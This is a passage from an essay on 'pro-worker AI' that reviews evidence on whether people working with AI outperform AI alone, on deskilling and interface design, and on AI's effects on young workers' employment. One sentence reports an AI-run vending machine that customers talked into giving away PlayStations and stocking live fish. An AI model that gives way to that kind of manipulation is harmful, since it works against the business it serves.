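Acemoglu's second question is whether experts or democratic institutions should decide the direction of such an important technology, and he favours democracy. This partly answers The Economist's question about "we". But a vote would not make "pro-worker" any clearer, since workers have conflicting interests. The two newcomers, for example, would outvote the expert driver on the navigation device.

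### What is left of the category

"Pro-worker" better describes how people use a tool in a particular market than the tool itself. Some supporters of pro-worker AI already use the term this way. MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI, explained* makes the benefits for workers conditional on how leaders "design and deploy" AI. Someone who calls Schneider Electric's maintenance assistant pro-worker, for instance, should specify whether this means pro-engineer or pro-electrician, and estimate how much more maintenance customers will buy and how many less qualified people will be able to do the work. Researchers could then compare the claim with wages and hiring a few years later.

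The distinction between automating the expert part of a job and the routine part holds up better against the objections, because designers can often tell which part they are automating. An engineer who writes software for bookkeepers knows whether it enters receipts or gives advice, but not whether small businesses will buy twice as much advice once it gets cheaper, or whether another company will release a program that gives the advice too. So a company can design a tool that leaves the expert work to people, but it can't promise them more jobs or better pay.

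## Do people working with AI do better than AI alone?

A company has a reason to keep people doing the expert part of a job only while they improve on what a machine could do alone. A hospital will want both a radiologist and a program if they read scans better together than either does separately, but not if the radiologist's involvement makes the readings less accurate than the program's own. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments with AI assistants, but most only compare people who have AI with people who don't. Far fewer also test the AI by itself, and only those help show how long augmentation can last.

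### Why an assistant can afford mistakes

The case for pro-worker AI depends partly on reliability. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that AI can make mistakes and still be useful as an assistant, but has to be almost flawless to work on its own. They cite an AI-run vending machine that customers talked into giving away PlayStations and stocking live fish.

Their standard for automation is too high, because a machine can fail often and still take over most of a job if its work is quick to check. Suppose a programming task takes a person eight hours at $100 an hour. An agent costs $20 per attempt and succeeds 70% of the time, and a programmer needs one hour to check each attempt. Each attempt costs $120 including the check, and a success takes about 1.4 attempts on average. The finished task therefore costs about $170 instead of $800, and the programmer spends over 80% fewer hours on it.

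Agents can already do many day-long programming tasks, so the reliability argument applies to programmers much less than it used to. It still holds where checking is slow. If the reviewer in the example needed seven hours, each finished task would cost over $1,000 and nobody would use the agent.

### People, AI, and the two together

The best-known evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools 370 results from 106 experiments. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper puts the results on a common scale, Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores in standard deviations.

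People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people working with AI scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. On the measures the researchers used, it would usually have been better to use only the stronger of the two.

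The loss occurred in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). When people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the combination did better (g = 0.19), though with only 34 results the true effect could be zero. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that creative work includes many routine parts that AI can take over, while in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then chose between the two answers.

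Whether people or the AI were better to begin with mattered even more. Where people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, and where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One group of experimenters found both results using the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate at each task. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. At classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

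Vaccaro and her co-authors think that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI. A little algebra shows how much they have to know. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*, and a person makes the final decision. She puts right a fraction *c* of the AI's mistakes and spoils a fraction *f* of its correct answers. Then

accuracy together = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c,

which is higher than *a* only if

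c ÷ f > a ÷ (1 − a).

| AI's accuracy alone | How many times likelier she must be to fix a wrong answer than to spoil a right one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

So a person who is quite good at catching mistakes can help a mediocre AI and harm an excellent one without changing at all.

The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier study. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, and removing the outliers among them reduces the shortfall to 0.20.

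The comparison is slightly unfair to human-AI combinations. When the person's and the AI's solo scores are close, luck helps decide which is higher, so using the higher score as the benchmark tends to overstate how well either does alone. The 2024 study also left out tasks that neither a person nor an AI could do alone, where working together would presumably help most. On the other hand, *AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many tested models that companies have since replaced with better ones.

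The second study is also a test of the reliability argument, because AI agents did most of the work. They found 15,495 papers, read the abstracts, picked out the 420 and extracted the numbers. The three researchers set the rules in advance and checked 30 papers at each stage. An agent from a rival company checked another 30 and agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts. That is well short of near-flawless reliability, and the researchers warn that early errors could affect every later stage. The researchers still trusted the agents with work they had previously found too laborious to repeat often.

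### Doctors with and without AI

Many of the most careful three-way comparisons are in medicine. In an early one, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave written cases to 50 physicians. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, physicians who could use the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, while those who couldn't had a median of 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

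In a 2026 trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether a better procedure would help. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case separately from the doctor, then list where the two agreed and disagreed and criticise both analyses. The 70 doctors worked through the same cases as in the earlier trial. They averaged 75% without AI, 82% when they saw the AI's opinion after giving their own, and 85% when they saw it first. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, which was not distinguishable from the scores of doctors who used it. The procedure closed most of the earlier gap between doctors using AI and AI alone, but there is no sign that the doctors improved on GPT-4's own performance. GPT-4 was also already an old model.

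In another experiment, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing an answer from CORA, an AI system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with CORA's help (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*).

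But the paper's counts imply that CORA's own answer was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have done better by copying it every time. They ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases that CORA got wrong, and with a wrong one in 67 of the 644 that it got right. They were therefore about three times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to change a right one to a wrong one. That ratio had to be above seven for them to do better than CORA, because CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong.

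People working with AI sometimes do better than AI alone. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 health professionals rated the medical validity of explanations about end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. About 85% of the explanations that physicians revised from AI drafts scored 4 or higher, compared with 65% of those that physicians wrote alone and 53% of those from AI alone. The 2024 meta-analysis also found that the combination did better on this kind of open-ended writing. However, the study used written scenarios at a single hospital, and it measured professionals' opinions of the explanations, not whether families understood them.

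*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan and colleagues) reports a trial using data from 107 real patients with suspected heart muscle disease. Nine general cardiologists assessed the patients with and without an AI system. The cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the AI's responses, such as a feature of a heart scan that the report did not mention. They usually caught these, and their assessments had fewer errors with the AI than without it. The trial did not test the AI alone, so it can't show how many of the AI's correct suggestions the cardiologists rejected.

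In August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, Vinod Khosla and two others arguing that AI alone may soon give better care than doctors who supervise it. The claim covers five mental tasks, including taking a patient's history and making a diagnosis. The evidence summarised in epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) includes a test in which OpenAI's o3 model put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internal medicine physicians managed 15.9% on a subset. The essay made an exception for radiology, where AI had not reliably beaten doctors. Two months later Microsoft announced a diagnostic system that was more than twice as accurate as generalist doctors on complex cases, according to Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026).

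Two of the essay's four authors, including Khosla, an investor, have a commercial interest in care without doctors. A more serious problem is that nearly all the evidence comes from written cases and simulations. Before an AI can solve a written case, someone must question and examine the patient and decide which details to write down, so "AI alone" often includes a good deal of a doctor's work.

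Without a doctor, people using a language model can do much worse at identifying a medical condition than the model alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, language models given a full description of a case identified the relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Members of the public who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people who looked things up however they liked. Those models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking the right questions. But until researchers test them on real patients, the case for AI alone is much stronger for interpreting information than for collecting it from patients.

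### Whether people learn or forget

How well a person can correct an AI depends on their skill, which working with AI may build or erode. The largest study of learning at work is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company. In stages, the company gave them an AI assistant that read their chats with customers and suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least skilled gained about 30%, while the most skilled became only slightly faster and their work got slightly worse.

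The assistant had learned from past conversations what successful agents tended to say, so it gave newcomers some of the best agents' know-how. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports a similar pattern among doctors treating strokes. With AI support, non-specialists went from making 60% of treatment decisions correctly to about 85%, while expert specialists showed no significant gain. This expertise-levelling is good for patients and customers, but it also makes experts less scarce.

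The customer-support agents also seem to have learned better ways of handling calls, rather than just pasting in the software's suggestions. When the software broke down, those who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced endoscopists in four Polish centres who had begun using AI that highlights suspicious growths during colonoscopies. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Harvey (2025) reports the result bluntly in *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers*. But nobody assigned the procedures at random, so the patients may have differed, or the doctors may have been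 busier. The drop also seems very fast for people who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they may have lost the habit of looking carefully more than the ability.

In an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, the effect of AI on learning depended on the kind of help it gave. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues report in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025) that students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more problems correctly than students without AI. However, they scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did about as well on the exam as those who had never had AI.

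If the endoscopists' decline is real and common, it makes supervising AI harder in the long run. As an AI becomes more accurate, a supervisor has to get better at telling its mistakes from its correct answers, but she has fewer mistakes to practise on and does less of the work herself. An employer who wants people to be able to check AI in ten years may have to pay them to do some of the work without it now, as airlines pay pilots to train in simulators.

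### Designs that help

In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested interfaces designed to make people think before they accept an AI's advice. In their experiment, 199 people tried to cut the carbohydrates in meals by replacing an ingredient, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the suggestion, or wait for it, or ask for it. They followed bad suggestions less often than people who simply saw the advice with an explanation. But people gave their worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that competes on how pleasant its software is to use has little reason to adopt them.

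Buçinca and colleagues later found a way to design AI advice so that people also learn from it. Most systems explain only why their own answer is right. In an experiment with 628 people, a system that also explained how its answer differed from the one a person would probably choose improved people's ability to make decisions by themselves, without reducing their accuracy while they used it. According to MIT Sloan, Buçinca also recommends varying the amount of help with the user's skill, the difficulty of the task and the AI's confidence.

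Her advice that people should form an opinion first doesn't always improve results. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than doctors who gave their own first. One possible reason is that the AI copied the doctors. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, and 3% of the time when the AI went first. A designer could prevent this by hiding the doctor's answer until the AI has finished its own.

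Explanations can also backfire. Citations help people spot unsupported answers, but they make people much more likely to accept a wrong answer that has support. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether CORA's citations supported its answer. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, seeing a supporting citation raised the physician's chance of correcting the mistake from 34% to 77%. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, seeing one cut the physician's chance of keeping the right answer from 92% to 35%.

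Dividing a task between people and AI may be more promising than having both do all of it. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis had given them separate parts in advance. By 2026 there were more, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations with some division of labour did better than those without, whether compared with people alone or with the better of people alone and AI alone. They caution that these experiments may also differ from the rest in other ways.

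A chatbot handled phone calls for Chinese couriers with impaired hearing, but it could not deliver the food itself. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, Chen and others (2025) found that the chatbot closed the gap in customer reviews between these couriers and their hearing colleagues. The couriers then outperformed those colleagues, as one would expect from their greater experience.

*Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists that Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School presented at the meeting. On one measure the AI read chest X-rays better than 78% of them, but its advice did not improve their accuracy on average because they paid too little attention to it. Rajpurkar proposed that AI should read the cases it is confident about and leave the rest to doctors, who would see its advice only when they were unsure.

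Here is how that might work with 1,000 hypothetical scans:

| Who reads the scans | Accuracy on 700 clear scans | Accuracy on 300 unclear scans | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 99% | 70% | 90.3% |
| Radiologist alone | 95% | 85% | 92.0% |
| AI reads clear scans, radiologist reads unclear ones | 99% | 85% | 94.8% |

Splitting the scans between the AI and radiologists beats using either alone, and it would beat having a radiologist second-guess the AI on clear scans. But it also automates 70% of the reading. Radiologists would keep the hard cases, which might raise their hourly pay, as it did for accounting clerks, but the hospital would need fewer of them unless it ordered many more scans. So making the best use of people's expertise can still leave many of those people worse off. Splitting the scans would also stop making sense once the AI got more than 85% of the unclear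 ones right.

### How long it lasted in chess

In chess, people working with computers were for some years stronger than any computer alone. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. At a 2005 online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, a strong player with an ordinary laptop could beat Hydra, a chess supercomputer. The winners were two American amateurs with three computers. They were weaker players than some of the grandmasters they faced, but better at working out which program to trust in which position. Kasparov concluded that a good process mattered more than a strong player or a strong machine.

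The advantage did not last, because chess programs kept improving. By the late 2010s, a person who overruled one was usually making a mistake. In correspondence chess, where players have days to consult their programs, nearly all top-level games now end in draws. People working with programs stayed stronger than programs alone for at least eight years after computers overtook the best person, and probably longer. But winning in 2005 mostly took skill at handling programs that had weaknesses, and that skill lost its value as the weaknesses disappeared.

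In most work, people should be able to improve on what AI does alone for longer than they could in chess. A chess program has complete information about the board, the rules never change, and it can play millions of games against itself to learn what wins. A doctor may smell alcohol on a patient's breath or know that the patient never takes his pills, and neither fact may be in the records. Treatments can also take months to show results. Chess is a better guide to work where all the information is on a screen and answers can be checked quickly. Programming and reading scans fit that description fairly well.

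### Where accuracy isn't the only thing people want

Professional chess has survived even though people no longer help computers play better. A chess program on a phone can beat any grandmaster, but audiences would rather watch grandmasters because they care about the contest between people. That demand doesn't depend on how good the machines get, but it supports only a small number of full-time players, since most fans want to watch the best.

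Doctors make a similar argument about themselves. The American Medical Association, which takes the opposite view to the *JAMA* essay, lists human connection among the things doctors provide, and its chief executive, John Whyte, said that "physicians have to be in the loop", according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). He gave the example of a patient who arrives at an emergency room with chest pain. This is an odd example, because that patient mostly wants to survive and might well prefer a machine if it were better at recognising heart attacks. A patient who has just learned that she is dying has more reason to want a person there.

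Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, hopes that AI will take over doctors' clerical work and give them more time to be present with their patients. That would clearly make their jobs better. But a hospital could instead use the time to book more appointments, and the software doesn't determine which it does.

Wanting a person there is also different from wanting that person's expertise. If an AI makes the diagnosis and a person explains it, the hospital needs someone kind and clear, and many more people have those qualities than have medical training. Such jobs could be plentiful and pleasant but pay much less than a doctor earns now. The physicians who improved the AI's end-of-life explanations used both medical knowledge and judgement about what to say, so the two may be hard to separate in practice.

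Rules can also keep experts in place. American insurers have no way to pay for care without a clinician, and liability law assumes that a person is supervising, as epocrates points out. People have good reasons to want someone accountable for a decision, especially one that takes away a person's freedom, home or children. A judge should be able to explain a sentence and face an appeal even if a program predicts reoffending better than she does. But if a rule's only purpose is to prevent errors, giving a person the final decision can cause more errors than it prevents once the machine is good enough.

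## Is AI replacing workers or assisting them so far?

Experiments can show what people add to a machine's work, but not whether employers will keep paying for it. As of late 2026, no national data show AI causing mass unemployment. Young people seem to be getting fewer of the jobs AI is best at, particularly in the United States, but researchers disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

### The American payroll data

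The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms that together employ over 26 million workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month.

They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could help with. Their main measure, by Tyna Eloundou and others, starts from an official list of each occupation's tasks. A task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if that would need extra software built around the model. If 6 of an occupation's 20 tasks count fully and another 8 count half, its exposure is (6 + 4) ÷ 20, or 50%.

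Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three fifths grew by about 10%. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

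Total employment at that age fell by only about 2%, not by a fifth, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss. Young workers in exposed jobs were no more likely to leave or be dismissed than before. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people for those jobs, so it mostly hurts people still looking for a first job.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that AI is better at replacing codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, than tacit knowledge, which comes with practice. New graduates have much more codified knowledge than tacit knowledge. As this theory predicts, employment grew more slowly for young workers in jobs that rely on codified knowledge, and faster for experienced workers in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge. But codified knowledge overlaps so much with education that the pattern for young workers is no longer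 statistically significant once the researchers account for how many graduates each occupation employs.

Base pay changed about as much in jobs exposed to AI as in others. This could be because salaries adjust slowly, or because AI takes over easy tasks in some jobs and expert tasks in others. Autor and Thompson found that these two changes have opposite effects on pay. The data also leave out bonuses and shares, which are largest in many of the most exposed jobs.

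### How people use AI in those jobs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Anthropic Economic Index to study whether AI is replacing workers or assisting them, which an exposure score cannot show. The index matches a sample of conversations with Anthropic's model, Claude, to occupational tasks. Claude also sorts the conversations into five types.

| Type of conversation | What happens | Counts as |
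|---|---|---|
| Directive | The user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little discussion | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Claude does the task and the user sends it back for changes | Automation |
| Task iteration | The user and Claude refine the work together | Augmentation |
| Learning | The user asks for an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | The user asks for feedback on their own work | Augmentation |

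In chats, neither augmentation nor automation is far ahead. Anthropic (2026) reports that augmentation made up 56% of conversations in January 2025 and automation 41%. Automation was slightly ahead by August, but augmentation led again in November, by 52% to 45%. PPC Land, a marketing news site, puts augmentation at 53% in February 2026.

Automation is much more common when businesses connect Claude to their own software through its programming interface, or API. In the March 2026 edition of the Index, Anthropic found that two automated uses had at least doubled their share of API traffic in three months. One was sales work, such as researching potential customers and drafting emails to them, and the other was monitoring markets and proposing trades.

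Even so, the automated share of API traffic fell sharply over the same period. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how the Index classifies workflows. Coding agents break a job into many small requests, and the Index labels each one separately, so a programmer who asks an agent to fix one bug may generate dozens of records. The shares are therefore percentages of records, not of working hours or money.

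Chat is also becoming a less useful guide to automation as people move to agents. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic compared how people wrote blog posts with Claude in different products. The median conversation in chat or Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office work, took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in Claude Code, its programming agent, contained a single request. If more office work moves to agents, automation could grow quickly even without a change in how people use chat.

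### Is the decline confined to automation?

To separate the two kinds of use, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with different amounts of one kind, holding constant the other kind and total Claude use. The table shows the difference in employment growth, in percentage points, associated with one standard deviation more of each kind.

| Age | More automation | More augmentation |
|---|---|---|
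| 22–25 | −9.8† | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −3.6† | +1.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4† |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 |

† Statistically significant at the 5% level.

For young workers, the decline is clearly associated with automation. It gets smaller with age, which is hard to explain with a factor like interest rates. The figure for the youngest group is similar, at −8.4, with usage data from September 2025 to April 2026.

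The evidence that augmentation creates jobs is much weaker. The estimated effect on the youngest workers could easily be zero, and it is slightly negative with the later usage data. Only workers over 40 seem to have gained, and not by much. So augmentation seems to have spared young workers' jobs without adding many.

Even the result for automation may not be causal. People hand AI tasks that are easy to describe, and those may also be easy to send abroad or to simplify with ordinary software. An occupation full of such tasks could have been shrinking without AI.

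### Why a conversation's form says little about pay

The Index classifies interactions between a user and a model, but wages depend on what happens afterwards. Suppose a shop owner asks Claude to translate her website in one go. The Index counts this as automation, but no translator loses work if she would never have hired one. Now suppose an analyst at a consulting firm spends an afternoon refining a report with Claude. The Index counts this as augmentation, but if Claude makes analysts so fast that the firm needs three instead of five, two lose their jobs. Much also depends on how many more reports clients buy when the price falls.

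Automation can also take away either the hard part of a job or the easy part. In its January report, Anthropic worked out what would be left of various occupations if workers stopped doing the tasks that Claude already performs. Travel agents would no longer plan complicated trips but would still buy tickets and collect payments. Property managers would no longer do bookkeeping and would spend more of their time negotiating contracts. By Autor and Thompson's reasoning, travel agents' pay should fall and property managers' should rise.

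For its June report, Anthropic linked the survey answers of about 9,700 people to their use of Claude. Those who automated the most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, and 57% of all respondents said AI had made their skills more valuable. But people who benefit from AI are probably more likely to use it heavily, and the survey left out anyone who had lost a job to AI and stopped using Claude. Respondents were less optimistic about others, and more than a third put the chance of a junior colleague losing their job within a year above 60%.

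### Other explanations for the gap

The payroll study's biggest difficulty is separating the effect of AI exposure from that of education. In every occupation in the least exposed fifth, at most 35% of workers are graduates, so comparing exposed jobs with unexposed ones partly compares graduate jobs with other jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, young workers' employment at firms with records going back to 2018 grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Accounting for education reduces the gap to about 9 points. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, employment fell overall and exposure made little difference.

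Something else may therefore have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may also be hurting them because of their education, since degrees mostly teach codified knowledge. In that case, controlling for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. Occupations with few graduates provide some support for this, because the gap between more and less exposed jobs persists there and extends to workers up to about 30.

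Exposed jobs also boomed during the pandemic, but by the time ChatGPT was released in November 2022, they had fallen back to roughly their 2018 and 2019 level relative to the least exposed jobs. They then kept declining for more than three years, which should not have happened if the end of the boom were the only cause. Interest rates do not explain the decline well either, since adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to them leaves the 18-point gap almost unchanged.

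Remote work is an explanation that is harder to dismiss. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found in data from job postings and professional profiles that it accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and fewer jobs for juniors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the ADP data and found that AI exposure still mattered. The two explanations may be connected, because work that someone can do entirely on a screen is easier to do from home and to give to an AI agent.

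The payroll data may exaggerate the national picture. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of jobs was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey whose estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where the gap exceeds 20 points in both. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the exposed jobs. Part of the difference may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses. ADP's clients also tend to be large, so some young people may have found similar work at small firms outside the sample.

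### Why measures of exposure disagree

Researchers use the word "exposure" for several things. Eloundou's measure estimates what a language model could do in principle. Anthropic's "observed exposure" counts the tasks that people already do with Claude. In the June survey, Anthropic asked people what share of their own work AI could do by itself. Their answers were generally lower than the theoretical measure and higher than the observed one.

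Anthropic's observed measure of AI exposure misses both a payroll clerk whose employer has banned AI and one who uses a competitor of Claude every day, though both have high theoretical exposure. The measure is likely to be more complete for programmers, because computing and mathematical work makes up about 30% of Claude's use but only 4% of American jobs. A theoretical measure has the opposite weakness, since it includes work that no employer has yet found worthwhile to give to AI.

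Two jobs with the same exposure score can also have different prospects. An accountant can move to her other tasks if AI can do half of them completely and none of the rest, but she may have no other tasks to move to if it can do half of every task. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites research finding that firms want less labour in occupations with higher average exposure, but that the drop is smaller when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks.

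Disagreement about how exposed jobs are to AI matters most for judging particular occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other measures of exposure, and with each one young people's employment fell by 10 to 13% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so their result probably does not depend on how Eloundou scored a few jobs.

### Studies that find less

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Denmark, where Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys about chatbot use to official employment records. In 2025 they found almost no effect on earnings or hours. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that their 2026 work finds no decline in early-career employment specific to workplaces that adopted AI.

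Their data record who adopted AI, which is much better than guessing from job titles. But comparing adopters with non-adopters can miss losses elsewhere. If one accounting firm adopts AI and wins clients from another, the adopter may hire while its rival cuts staff, and AI will look good for employment even if total employment falls. A non-adopter may also stop hiring juniors because it expects to use AI next year.

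American studies of firms that adopt AI have found mixed results for entry-level hiring. One links adoption to slower hiring of junior workers, while another finds that firms using Copilot, a coding assistant, hired more entry-level software engineers. The second finding is evidence against the idea that AI always replaces beginners, though growing firms may be quicker both to hire and to buy new tools.

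France looks more like the United States. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Yet total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

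Fewer people were also leaving French jobs, which may explain part of the fall in hiring. Suppose a firm of 100 people normally loses and replaces ten a year. If only six leave, it hires 40% fewer people while employing just as many. That would be bad for young people even though AI had not replaced anyone. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) also points out that the French office jobs where junior hiring fell tend to be ones people can do from home, so remote work is a possible explanation in France too.

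Statistics Canada's November 2026 study offers less support for the view that AI is replacing workers, as MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* indicates. According to Head Topics' report on the study, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. This suggests a wider problem in the Canadian job market, though AI could also have had a smaller effect.

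Some of the clearest early effects were on freelancers, whose clients can stop hiring them at short notice. AI replaced some freelance work and increased demand for other kinds. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Demand for freelance translation also fell, while demand for machine-learning programming grew by 24%.

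Employers mostly report hiring less rather than laying off staff. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) found this pattern in interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Genre and Parpais, who surveyed some 7,000 French firms for the Banque de France in early 2026, found that firms expect AI to moderately reduce employment over the next three years. These answers are useful because an employer may know why a vacancy stayed empty, which payroll records cannot show. But employers may overstate AI's role, because it is more comfortable to tell an interviewer that the company is using AI than that it is short of money.

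### Forecasts of job losses

In July 2026, Acemoglu predicted that AI might replace fewer than 5% of jobs within ten years. That is close to the 4.6% he published in 2024, though the earlier figure was for tasks, not jobs. He started from an estimate that AI could do or assist with about 20% of the work in the American economy, then assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that work, a figure from research on computer vision. The assumption about profitability looks much less safe now that agents can finish day-long programming tasks.

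Amodei expects far more disruption. In May 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The payroll data do not yet show change that fast. The gap for young workers in exposed jobs grew by about four percentage points in the year to June 2026, and at that pace it would take nearly eight more years to reach 50%. But the pace could change, since neither AI progress nor adoption is steady.

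The same data are compatible with Acemoglu's forecast. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and in 2022 a little over half of them were in the exposed jobs. Even if AI caused the whole gap, the missing jobs would be only about 1% of employment in the sample. AI could therefore have a modest effect on total employment and still make it very hard for a generation of graduates to start an office career.

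Anthropic also tried to model the middle ground in *Scenarios for our Economic Future*. In its scenarios, unemployment in 2030 stays within its historical range if AI at most doubles the normal rate of economic growth, and wages stay flat or rise, depending on the industry. Wages and job prospects for knowledge workers get worse only if growth is faster than ever before. The forecasts therefore differ more on how soon AI will be able to do most office work than on what happens once it can.

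### What the critics' argument predicts

If the pursuit of AGI were steering companies toward replacing workers, employment should fall where people hand whole tasks to AI, and AI should create too little new work to make up for the lost jobs. Labour's share of income should also fall, and pay should drop in jobs where AI can do the expert tasks.

The American payroll data fit the first prediction fairly well for young workers and poorly for everyone else. Workers over 40 have done slightly better in jobs with more augmentation, which suggests that the same models assist some people while replacing others. The data do not show the predicted drop in base pay.

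It is too early to tell whether AI is creating enough new work. The Economic Index matches conversations to tasks that already exist, so it will mostly miss new ones, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. Official lists of occupations are even slower to include new work. A fall in labour's share of income would be easier to detect, but many other things affect it. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine even AI's total effect on employment.

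None of these patterns would show that AGI is the reason, either. A company that only wanted to cut its wage bill could buy a narrow customer service program and stop hiring junior staff. A better test would track hiring and pay for several years at similar workplaces, some using general agents and others using tools designed to build workers' expertise.

Anthropic is an example of an early adopter of general agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 its interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Output per person had risen, junior roles made up a smaller share of technical hiring, and managers cared more about judgement and less about technical expertise. These changes are close to what the critics fear for beginners. But the agents also produced so much that even non-technical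 employees would have needed half their working week to read it all, and some of them now spend their time building tools to keep track of it.

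## Can policy change which kind of AI is built?

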